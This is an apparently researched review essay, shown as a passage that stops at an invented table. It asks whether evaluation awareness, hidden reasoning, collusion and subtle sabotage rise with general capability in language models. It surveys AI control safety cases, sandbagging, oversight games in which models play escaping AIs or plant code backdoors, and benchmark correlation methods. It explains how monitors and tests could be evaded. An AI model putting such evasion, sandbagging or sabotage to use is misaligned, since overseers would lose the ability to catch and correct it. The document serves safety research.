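# Do the skills that AI control depends on staying weak lag behind general capability as models scale?

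## Which skills must stay weak, and what would it mean for them to lag behind?

AI control is an approach to AI safety in which developers try to deploy a model safely even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals they did not intend. They test the model before release, monitor what it writes and does, limit what it can reach, and review its work. These safeguards depend on the model being unable to defeat them. The models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and now write software, run experiments and operate computers with little supervision. Their general capability, the broad competence that raises a model's scores on most benchmarks together, keeps rising. If the skills needed to defeat a safeguard rise with it, the safeguard may fail at about the time the model becomes worth deploying.

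### Control and alignment

Alignment is the more ambitious project of building a model that robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as sufficient but not necessary for control, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but developers might also control an unaligned one with enough safety measures. The main difficulty, which the paper raises in a footnote, is that what counts as "enough" depends on how capable the system is, and researchers dispute whether any measures suffice for a highly capable one.

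Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, treat alignment and control as successive lines of defence. The first is training that gives the model the right goals. The second assumes that this training failed and treats the model much as a security department treats an untrusted insider. The second line is needed because nobody can yet demonstrate that the first has worked. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, conclude that a developer cannot base a safety claim mainly on alignment, since researchers hardly agree on what a strong argument for alignment would look like. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, still call the field of control "nascent".

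### Arguments from what a model cannot do

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Balesni and colleagues sketch such cases for scheming, by which they mean a model covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and they break the risk into a product of three probabilities:

P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome follows, if it does)

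A developer needs only one of these three factors to be very small. The first concerns the model's ability, alignment would shrink the second, and the third depends on both the model's ability and the obstacles in its way.

An inability argument is a case that a system is safe because it lacks the skill needed to cause a given harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the strictest form, which claims that a system is too weak to be dangerous even if its developer published it openly and removed every restriction. To support this claim, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists strategies by which an unrestricted system could cause harm. The team then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those strategies could also do. Developers train the model further on these tasks, and if it still fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability. That conclusion is only as reliable as the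 elicitation, meaning the prompting or training used to bring out a model's full ability.

Few people expect this kind of argument to last. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and that developers will need other arguments once their systems cross dangerous thresholds. Shah and colleagues thought inability arguments suited the models of 2025 but warned that they "may stop applying soon". Balesni and colleagues work through an example, with invented test results, of an agent that can do six to eight hours of a research engineer's work on its own. They expected leading developers to reach that level by early 2026. In the example, the developers can no longer argue either that the agent is unable to scheme or that it is unable to do harm.

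Balesni and colleagues class the control argument as a form of inability argument that takes safeguards into account, claiming that the model cannot do the damage past the safeguards in place. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) instead treats control as an alternative to inability. It contrasts a system that cannot cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it, with one that could but operates under restrictions that stop it. The first description is more revealing, because it shows which skills matter. A control argument can still hold if the model is an excellent programmer, or even an excellent hacker, but not if it reliably fools the monitor. The argument therefore depends on weakness in a smaller group of skills than dangerous abilities in general. These are the control-critical skills, which must stay weak for the safeguards to hold.

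### The four skills

Bengio and colleagues list many abilities a system might need to escape human control, including long-range planning, persuasion and copying itself to new machines. Four skills deserve separate treatment because each acts directly on a safeguard.

*Evaluation awareness* is the ability to recognise, in words or only internally, that a situation is a test. It is part of situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. Testing before release depends on this skill staying weak, as do the honeypots used in it, which are staged opportunities to misbehave that show testers whether a model will take them. Bengio and colleagues warn that where models can tell a test from real use, dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release. Honeypots can mislead testers even when evaluation awareness is weak. Balesni and colleagues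 point out that a model could mistake a honeypot for a genuine opportunity and still pass it up because the gain did not seem worth the risk of getting caught.

*Hidden reasoning* threatens a different safeguard, which is overseers' ability to read the chain of thought that many current models write out before they answer or act. A model could do its real reasoning internally and write down the steps its overseers expect. Balesni and colleagues grade scheming reasoning by how easily an observer could catch it. Visible reasoning is plain to any person or AI system reading the model's outputs. Obfuscated reasoning is in the outputs too, but a reader could miss it. Hidden reasoning, in their strict sense, happens where overseers don't see it, either in the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through its network) or in a scratchpad that nobody monitors. They consider it much harder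 to show that monitoring is reliable once a model can obfuscate its reasoning, and currently impossible once it can reason entirely out of view.

Researchers study two abilities that could lead there. One is steganographic reasoning, in which a model does the reasoning it needs inside text that appears to be about something else. The other is no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) reasoning, in which a model solves a task without writing out any intermediate steps. No-CoT reasoning is not sinister in itself, but overseers cannot read the steps that a model leaves unwritten.

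People can't read everything a busy model produces, so developers use other models to monitor it. Shah and colleagues expect this monitoring to benefit from progress in AI, because AI monitors can work at the necessary scale with some of the flexibility of a human reviewer. *Collusion* would cancel that benefit. In collusion, several models, or copies of one model, cooperate against the intentions of their overseers. Shah and colleagues therefore ask that any control argument account for monitors that are themselves misaligned and choose not to report what they see.

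*Subtle sabotage* means damaging a task in a way that looks like honest work or an honest mistake. The safeguard against it is review of the finished work, which matters a great deal when AI systems carry out research that later safety decisions depend on. Balesni and colleagues' examples of research sabotage include convincingly faking evaluation results and plausibly omitting negative findings from a safety report. A closely related skill is *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability, which undermines the tests themselves.

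These skills depend on one another. According to Uuk and colleagues, a model must recognise a capability test before it can sandbag it, so weak evaluation awareness would also limit sandbagging. Evaluators can also look for an intention to sandbag in the model's written reasoning, but only while the model cannot conceal that reasoning. Developers would therefore lose more than one safeguard if models became better at hiding their reasoning. It is also uncertain whether these four skills are the full set, since Balesni and colleagues know of no agreed procedure for showing that a list of dangerous abilities is complete.

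### Being able to and being inclined to

Researchers distinguish between capability, what a model can do when it tries, and propensity, what it tends to do unprompted. Bengio and colleagues treat them as separate conditions for a loss of control, and add a third, a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. An experiment in which a model sabotages code on instruction therefore shows little about whether it would do so uninstructed. Likewise, a model that has never sabotaged code may still be skilled at it.

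The argument for control depends mainly on what a model is capable of. Developers who rely on control assume the worst about the model's propensities and check whether the safeguards hold anyway. In the control evaluations that Shah and colleagues describe, a red team may prompt or train the model to attempt a stand-in for real harm, because testing the safeguards requires an attacker that is trying to get past them.

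Uuk and colleagues concede that some capabilities are difficult to separate from propensities. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists both incapacity and trained refusal of forbidden requests as examples of limits intrinsic to the model. But a model that refuses to give instructions may still know them, and further training could undo the refusal, so for control purposes trained refusal counts as a propensity.

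Measuring these skills also raises a problem of circularity. A capability test works only if the model tries, and a model that can sandbag (deliberately underperform) may not try. One solution is to argue that the model is too weak to sandbag, but Balesni and colleagues note that this argument is unavailable when the test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires.

### Lockstep, lag and separation

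A control-critical skill could relate to general capability in three ways. It is in *lockstep* if the two rise at about the same time, so that a model somewhat better at programming and mathematics is also somewhat better at, say, spotting tests. It shows a *lag* if it rises with general capability but later, after several generations of models have improved at ordinary work. It shows *separation* if it does not depend on general capability, so that a far stronger model may be no better at it than a weak one.

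Separation at a low level would suit control best, because developers could then make models more capable without making them more evasive. But control may only need models to become useful before they can evade safeguards, by a margin large enough to use, even if they eventually gain the skill to evade them. Let U be the level of general capability at which a model becomes useful for some job, and E the level at which it becomes able to evade the safeguards around that job. If U is lower than E, developers can use models between the two levels while the safeguards still hold. A lag widens this range, whose width is E − U. Under lockstep the range may be narrow or missing, though strong enough safeguards could keep it open, since E depends on what the model has to defeat as well as on how skilled it is.

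In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such a stretch a "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety research and risk assessment but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. He is far from sure that a usable one exists, and even less sure that it would last. He also acknowledges a rival view, that AI labour will remain unhelpful, unsafe or both until human researchers have made radical progress on alignment. As he understands it, the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, holds a stronger version, that even this progress would require enhanced humans.

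Much of this disagreement is about where U lies. If the useful job is fixing software bugs or running experiments that people have designed, U is low and a modest lag may be enough. If the job is solving alignment outright, U may be so high that any system able to do it could also see through its safeguards, which would leave no range of capability where a system is useful but still controllable. Someone can be optimistic about the first kind of job and pessimistic about the second, so a claim that "control works" means little unless its author names the job. Carlsmith allows that different uses of AI for safety might have different sweet spots.

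E can change too. Better countermeasures raise it, and AI systems can help build them. E also depends on how the safeguards fit together. If a deployment is safe only when every safeguard holds, the first control-critical skill to emerge determines E, even if the other three lag far behind. If the safeguards overlap, so that a reviewer would catch what the monitor missed, several skills have to emerge before the deployment becomes unsafe.

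The same capability gap between U and E could last for years or weeks, depending on how fast developers move through it. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will speed up the research that produces their successors. Carlsmith therefore treats staying in the sweet spot as a separate task, which may require significant restraint from developers who could go further.

Developers would also need advance warning that the lag is ending. Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capability makes no large sudden jumps when computing power and research effort grow gradually, and they rely on this to test their safeguards step by step. A single skill need not behave the same way. Balesni and colleagues review evidence that some abilities improve smoothly with scale while others seem to appear abruptly, although the choice of metric explains part of the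 abruptness. If a skill stayed flat through many generations of models and then jumped, it would seem on a plot to be lagging safely behind general capability until the model in which it jumped.

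## Why might these skills rise with general capability, and why might they not?

Getting past a safeguard mostly takes ordinary abilities. To sabotage research without a reviewer noticing, a model has to understand the research, plan several steps ahead and guess what the reviewer will check. Developers already try to improve models' understanding and planning, because customers pay for these abilities. The shared-ingredients argument concludes that control-critical skills will rise in lockstep with general capability. It assumes that these skills consist largely of general abilities, and that training for ordinary work improves those abilities. If both assumptions hold, models will get better at evading oversight without anyone teaching them to.

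### Shared ingredients

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of benchmarks for deception by language models, applies this reasoning to strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone because this advances an objective it is pursuing. Strategic deception requires situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe and intend. According to the review, frontier models increasingly have all three.

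*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains why theory of mind belongs on the list: a model cannot deliberately deceive someone unless it can represent that person as having beliefs that might be false. It also describes experiments consistent with these skills rising alongside general capability. GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. In *Hoodwinked*, a game of hidden killers, GPT-4 ávoided being caught as the killer more often than smaller models did. However, it is unclear whether size, memorised text or newer training methods produced the improvement. If it came from a particular training method, the skill need not keep improving as developers make models larger.

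In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Redwood Research, which works on AI control, expects more capable models to be better at opaque reasoning, the kind that does not appear in their text, and at carefully sabotaging safety research. But it concedes that the relationship between opaque and open reasoning in future systems "isn't entirely obvious".

There is some evidence that awareness, broadly defined, rises with general capability. *AwarenessBench* (2026) scored 18 models between 45.8 and 66.1, and larger and more advanced models tended to do better. The trend was not strict among the top models, where GPT-5-Thinking (63.6) scored below two earlier models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The benchmark also covers many kinds of awareness, so a high score does not mean that a model is good at recognizing when it is being tested.

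Some of the ingredients may not be rising at all. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) compared a series of models with publicly available weights and found that reading comprehension had improved across the series, but theory of mind had not developed comparably. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 might have been a one-time improvement, so the two findings need not conflict. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither size nor the standard ways of improving reasoning reliably make them better at strategic social behaviour. Collusion depends on coordination, so the shared-ingredients argument is weakest for collusion.

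The argument would be much weaker if models kept improving at planning, theory of mind and machine learning, each tested separately, but got no better at the evasive skill that should combine them.

### Knowledge of the safeguards

A more specific argument that these skills rise in lockstep with general capability applies to safety research. To improve a monitor, a model has to know how monitors work and where they fail, and the same knowledge would help it evade one. For this job, the level at which a model becomes useful (U) might therefore be close to the level at which it can evade its safeguards (E).

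Models' factual knowledge also seems to grow quickly with size. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found that scores on memorised facts rose about twice as steeply with the logarithm of model size as scores on linguistic competence (slopes of 0.059 and 0.029). If models learn facts about safeguards the way they learn other facts, larger models will know more of them.

Developers could try leaving those facts out of the training data. O'Brien and three co-authors at Geodesic Research and Redwood Research trained models from scratch with and without text about subversion strategies and the defences against them. The filtered models knew significantly less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that a different kind of filter works better on larger models. A forum post, *The case for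 removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, proposes a much broader cut. It argues that developers would lose little good data, because alignment material makes up a tiny fraction of datasets with trillions of tokens (word fragments).

Filtering has a weak point, though, because a model that is supposed to improve a monitor needs a description of that monitor, and so will learn some of what the filter kept from it. The argument from knowledge would fail if a filtered model did safety research as well as an unfiltered one but was still worse at getting past the safeguards, even after reading everything the research required.

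### Skills that training does not reward

The missing-incentive argument is a reason to expect these skills to lag behind general capability. Much of a current model's competence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs that score well, so a skill that never affects the score is not trained directly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that training disproportionately favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. It predicts that most other capabilities will emerge less evenly than those in cyber operations.

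*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) applies a version of the argument to written reasoning. Training shapes the chain of thought to help produce a high-reward answer, and a monitor then uses that text for a different purpose. If concealment does not increase reward, training does not push the model towards it. Some rewards do favour concealment, for instance when developers penalise whatever a monitor flags.

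Current models' reasoning is at least consistent with this. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the reasoning of several frontier models on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The models did well on both. The team warns that changes in training or architecture could end this, and that the method does not replace tests on models that are deliberately evasive.

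A neglected ability can even get worse as others improve. *From Hallucination to Scheming* cites the AbstentionBench benchmark, which uses 20 datasets to test whether models decline to answer when a question has no good answer. Training models to reason better reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average, and scaling helped little. Abstaining is not a way to evade oversight, but the example shows that general progress does not improve every skill.

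Models also pick up skills nobody set out to reward, which is the main difficulty for the missing-incentive argument. The forum post *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* gives the example of jailbreaking (getting another model to ignore its restrictions), which models have become fairly good at without explicit training. It adds that a system good enough at AI research could work on its own shortcomings, in which case general capability would eventually make up for the skills that training had neglected.

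Training may also reward a control-critical skill indirectly. A program or another model grades much of what a model does during training, and the model can earn more reward by working out what the grader rewards. That is close to recognising a test, so the missing-incentive argument is probably weaker for evaluation awareness than for the other skills. A skill that rose steadily in models whose training had never rewarded it, even indirectly, would be evidence against the argument, but outsiders can rarely inspect a frontier model's training closely enough to rule out such rewards.

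### Limits of design, practice and luck

Models may be unable to learn some skills, however strongly training rewards them. Current models do a limited amount of computation for each token and use the chain of thought to carry out longer sequences of steps, so they can't skip written reasoning on tasks that need it.

But this limit depends on the design. Redwood Research expects future systems to increasingly pass information between steps in an opaque internal form, called "neuralese", instead of in words. Such a change could remove the limit abruptly, in a way that would be hard to predict from the general capability scores of earlier models. Even without a design change, the architecture argument would be wrong if today's kind of model began solving, without writing anything down, the long problems that now take it pages of reasoning.

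Lack of practice could hold a skill back too. A deployed model seldom finds out whether a reviewer noticed a flaw, so it has little chance to learn which flaws go unnoticed. Copies of a model that have never worked together have had no chance to settle on a common plan. But models are trained on a lot of text about how people deceive one another, and developers who train models to work in teams would be giving them practice in coordination, even if unintentionally. If models succeeded on their first attempts and practice barely improved their results, lack of practice would not be holding them back.

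Even if the shared-ingredients argument is right, the ingredients may develop at different times. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) separated three capabilities in scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The first, simple counting and formula reading, rose fastest with model size. The second, which covers logical steps and intuitions about things like sarcasm, came later. Only the largest models had much of the third, which covers multi-step reasoning and keeping track of changing states. Methods that fit one dominant factor had confused capability with scale. A control-critical skill that needs all its ingredients would appear only when the slowest one did.

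A skill that requires an unbroken run of successes could appear even later. Suppose a deception takes ten steps and fails if a reviewer notices any of them. A model that gets each step past the reviewer 80 per cent of the time will complete the deception about 11 per cent of the time, and one that does so 95 per cent of the time will complete it about 60 per cent of the time. Errors matter less in ordinary work, where a model can usually correct them and try again. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is rarely true in practice, but it shows how a skill could lag for several generations of models and then improve very fast.

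### The gap between a model and its monitor

Whether a safeguard holds depends on the skill of both the monitored model and its overseer, and AI monitors improve too.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this as a set of games between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. They gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

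P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 per cent chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time.

The researchers then asked how a model's rating in a game depends on its general ability, g. For g they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Their formula for the rating in a game, D, has three parts:

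D(g) = D₁ when g ≤ g₁

D(g) = D₁ + α(g − g₁) when g₁ < g < g₂

D(g) = D₂ when g ≥ g₂

Below g₁ the model can't play the game properly, so a little more general ability makes no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points in the game, where α = (D₂ − D₁)/(g₂ − g₁). Above g₂ the model gains nothing more, like an expert at noughts and crosses who already plays perfectly. We would expect α to be close to zero if these skills were separate from general capability, and g₁ to be well above the level at which models become good at ordinary work if the skills lagged behind.

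All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple counting game. The team then fitted curves to four oversight games, using 14 models with Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377:

- In *Mafia*, five villagers (the Guards) try to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them. Both roles improved with general ability, and the Guards improved faster.
- In *Debate*, two Houdinis argue opposite answers to a question and a Guard decides who is right. Judges improved on most of the question sets, while debaters stayed level.
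- In *Wargames*, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays its monitor. Only the monitors clearly improved.
- In *Backdoor Code*, a Houdini plants a hidden flaw in a program and a Guard inspects the code. Guards began with an advantage, but Houdinis gained more from general ability.

The slopes matter most here. If a developer upgrades both models by t points of general ability, and both are on the sloping part of their curves, the Guard's lead changes by (a − b) × t, where a is the Guard's slope and b is the Houdini's. Upgrading both together would help the Guard in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but the Houdini in Backdoor Code.

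In Backdoor Code, stronger models planted more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those from weaker models. This suggests that stealth, the part of sabotage that matters for control, lags behind general capability. The evidence is thin, however, because the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released far stronger ones.

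Developers may also be unable to upgrade the monitor as fast as the model it oversees, because they need a monitor they can trust. Redwood Research suggests evaluating models for properties such as opaque reasoning, partly to decide which weaker models developers can treat as trusted. Engels and colleagues examine nested scalable oversight, a way to extend that trust to stronger models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one.

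Let L be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, d the gap in their ratings at the game, and n the number of steps. In step j, counting from 0, a Guard rated j·a·L/n faces a Houdini rated d − b·L + (j + 1)·b·L/n. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability is the product of the Guard's chances at each step. When both slopes equal 1, this becomes

P(success) = [1 + 10^((d − L + L/n)/400)]^(−n)

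Each added step makes every contest easier for the Guard but adds another chance to fail. If L is 400 and d is 0, one step succeeds 50 per cent of the time, two steps 58 per cent and three steps 56 per cent, so two steps are best.

From their fits to four games, Engels and colleagues calculated that at a gap of 400 points in general capability, oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 in Mafia, 10.0 in Backdoor Code and 9.4 in Wargames. The team's plain-language summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, adds that the chances fall quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000. Wargames has the lowest rate even though its Guards gain more from general ability than their opponents do, so gaining faster does not guarantee safety if the overseer starts far enough behind. These figures do not estimate how often real oversight would fail, since playing an escaping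 AI in a story, for example, is very different from escaping.

Better monitors may also share the monitored model's weaknesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared the errors of 130 models on two broad benchmarks, grouping models of similar performance and comparing only those from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. A monitor might therefore score much higher than its predecessor and still miss the same flaws that the monitored model misses. Those flaws would more likely be unintentional errors than sabotage, but a model that had identified a shared blind spot could exploit it to hide sabotage.

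Human overseers don't improve nearly as fast. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known research on scaling human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce. It also reports no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols (weaker overseers supervising stronger systems) in production. Redwood Research expects companies to give more capable models more access and autonomy because doing so is productive. This would lower E even if the models' evasive skills stayed the same.

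The case for relying on relative skill would fail if monitors caught less and less even when developers upgraded them alongside the models they watch. Collusion would also undermine it, even in Debate, which assumes that the two debaters are opponents.

| Argument | Evaluation awareness | Hidden reasoning | Collusion | Subtle sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ingredients | Lockstep | Lockstep, if opaque reasoning improves along with open reasoning | Lag, because models still coordinate poorly | Lockstep with programming and research skill |
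| Knowledge of safeguards | Lockstep, as models learn how tests work | Lockstep in knowing what monitors look for, which is not the same as being able to hide it | Little effect unless models can also coordinate | Lockstep, as models learn what reviewers check |
| Missing incentive | A short lag at most, since guessing what a grader wants can pay | Separation, while concealment earns nothing | Separation or lag, until developers train models in teams | Lockstep in making flaws that work, separation in concealing them |
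| Architecture | Little effect, since spotting a test may take few steps | A low ceiling until designs change | Lag, where a plan needs long reasoning | Lag, where a plan needs long reasoning |
| Lack of practice, or many steps that must all succeed | Little effect | Lag, where a long line of thought must stay hidden throughout | Lag, then possibly a fast rise | Lag, then possibly a fast rise |
| Relative skill | Depends on whether tests become realistic as fast as models learn to spot them | Depends on whether monitors get better at reading as fast as models get better at hiding | Better monitors help only if they do not join in | Depends on whether reviewers gain more from general ability than saboteurs do |

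## How is the link between one skill and general capability measured?

Researchers can test these predictions by scoring many models on both one skill and general capability, then checking whether the two scores rise together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worked out a simple way to do this for safety benchmarks. They suspected that many of these benchmarks mostly measured general capability, which would let developers pass off an ordinary improvement in their models as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. The same calculation works for an evasive skill.

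### From a table of scores to one number

Ren and colleagues began with a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They analysed 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, separately from 26 chat models, which developers have also trained to follow instructions. Some benchmarks are harder than others or spread the models out more, so the team rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each entry then shows how far a model is above or below average on that benchmark.

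They then used principal component analysis to reduce each row to a single number. If B₁, B₂, …, B₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores, its general capability score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w₁₂B₁₂

The weights in S are the ones that spread the models out as much as possible. Their squares must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone would increase the spread. This weighted sum is the first principal component. When models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others, the weights are positive and S works like an overall score.

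S captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in scores among the chat models and 78.3 per cent among the base models. With enough models, it would have captured about 8 per cent of the variation across 12 unrelated benchmarks.

Finally, the team ranked the models by S, ranked them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and there are no ties, then

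ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. The measure does not require the relationship to be a straight line. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses rank correlations to compare benchmarks because scores flatten out as models approach the top of a test.

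### Which benchmarks followed general capability

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues correlated the general benchmarks with one another and found a mean of 0.675. They treat anything below 0.40 as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | A higher score means that the model | Correlation with general capability |
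|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long passages better | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms better | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | repeats fewer common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people would prefer | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups more equally | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | shows less stereotyping | 0.285 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists more attempts to get round its restrictions | −0.314 |
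| MACHIAVELLI | behaves more ethically in text-based games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −0.668 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | knows less that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.875 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. It was hard to predict which ones would, even among benchmarks on the same subject. Older tests of robustness to misleading text correlated strongly with general capability (0.815 for ANLI), while resistance to jailbreaks did not. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model knows what is right, and MACHIAVELLI, which tests how it acts, correlated with general capability in opposite directions.

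None of these benchmarks tests evaluation awareness, hidden reasoning, collusion or subtle sabotage. WMDP is the most relevant to control because it measures a dangerous capability. Its correlation with general capability is negative because the scoring treats ignorance as safe, so hazardous biological knowledge rises very closely with general capability. The correlations for chemical and cyber knowledge were similar (−0.811 and −0.860). Customers have little reason to pay for most of this knowledge, so the finding counts against the missing-incentive argument, at least for skills that are mainly factual knowledge. It is weaker evidence about skills that a model would have to practise.

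### Is there one general capability?

The method assumes that a single number can represent general capability. Psychologists have made a similar assumption about people for over a century, since Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that "general intelligence" in this tradition describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has.

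Later studies have also found one dominant dimension in models' scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The first component captured 79.4 per cent of the variation and was the only one larger than random data would be likely to produce. But Zhu also hid each of four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the rest. A simple average explained about 77 per cent of the variation, while three separate factors explained about 81 per cent. The three factors lost this advantage with prediction methods that fitted the data less well. One number therefore captures most of the differences between models, but probably not all.

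The number of dimensions researchers find also depends on their method. Principal components mix the variation that benchmarks share with the variation specific to each one, so a single unusual benchmark can distort them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) instead uses factor analysis, which models only the shared variation. According to Zhu, that study found eight factors in the scores of 60 models, while an earlier one found three in the scores of 29, and the difference comes partly from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep.

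*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the dominant dimension may partly measure model size. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), the first component rose clearly with the computing power used for training, while the second and third stayed almost flat.

Epoch AI takes a different route to a general score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit

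score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit can place models on one scale even if they never took the same tests, which principal component analysis cannot do without filling in the missing scores. Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity.

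The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to continuously updated data. Epoch sets the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Across 53 models, the index has a rank correlation of 0.918 with Chatbot Arena, so two very different measures of general capability put models in nearly the same order.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation that remains after removing the general dimension. The first component captured about half of the variation in the data behind the index. A second component, only borderline significant, was higher for models that were good at working as agents but bad at vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. According to the post, this is a bit of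 evidence that developers' priorities shape what their models are good at.

Such differences matter when researchers choose a test to represent general capability. *SimBench* (2025) tested how well models simulate human behaviour, a skill that may help a model guess what a reviewer expects. Across eight models, this skill correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with a set of advanced mathematics problems. A researcher who used the mathematics problems to represent general capability could easily conclude that the skill was lagging.

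### Applying the method to deception

Recent studies have compared deception, which many forms of evasion involve, with general capability scores. *DecepEval* (2026) tested models in ordinary conditions and in conditions meant to induce deception, then compared the results with the closest available capability benchmark. When induced to deceive, stronger models generally deceived less in tool-use tasks but showed a weak tendency to deceive more in coding tasks. Among models of similar coding ability, Claude models deceived more than GPT models when induced, so capability alone cannot explain how often models deceive.

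A raw rate of deception is hard to interpret, because a model may mislead people when it is merely confused. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) therefore measured how much more often a model's messages contradicted its actions in a game where misleading the other player could benefit the model than in games where it could not. It then compared this difference with scores on two reasoning tests. The relationships were in the predicted direction, though at least one was not statistically significant.

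*Propensity Inference* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also measures changes in behaviour rather than absolute rates. The researchers divided models into four groups by capability and measured how much different changes in circumstances altered the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. More capable groups were more sensitive to conflicts between goals. All three studies mainly measure propensity rather than skill.

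### Why a high correlation can hide a lag

A rank correlation shows whether two skills rise together, but not how far apart they are. An invented example makes this clear. Suppose that every skill follows a logistic curve in a general score g:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − m)/w))

Here m is the midpoint, where the model succeeds half the time, and w is the width, which sets how gradually the skill improves. Ho and colleagues fit the same kind of curve to benchmarks, with w equal to 1/α. An ordinary skill has a midpoint of 145 and a width of 10. Both evasive skills have a midpoint of 165, with a width of 10 for the gradual one and 3 for the steep one.

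| General score (invented) | Ordinary skill | Gradual evasive skill | Steep evasive skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 62.2% | 18.2% | 0.7% |
| 155 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 3.4% |
| 160 | 81.8% | 37.8% | 15.9% |
| 167 | 90.0% | 55.0% | 66.1% |
| 175 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 96.6% |

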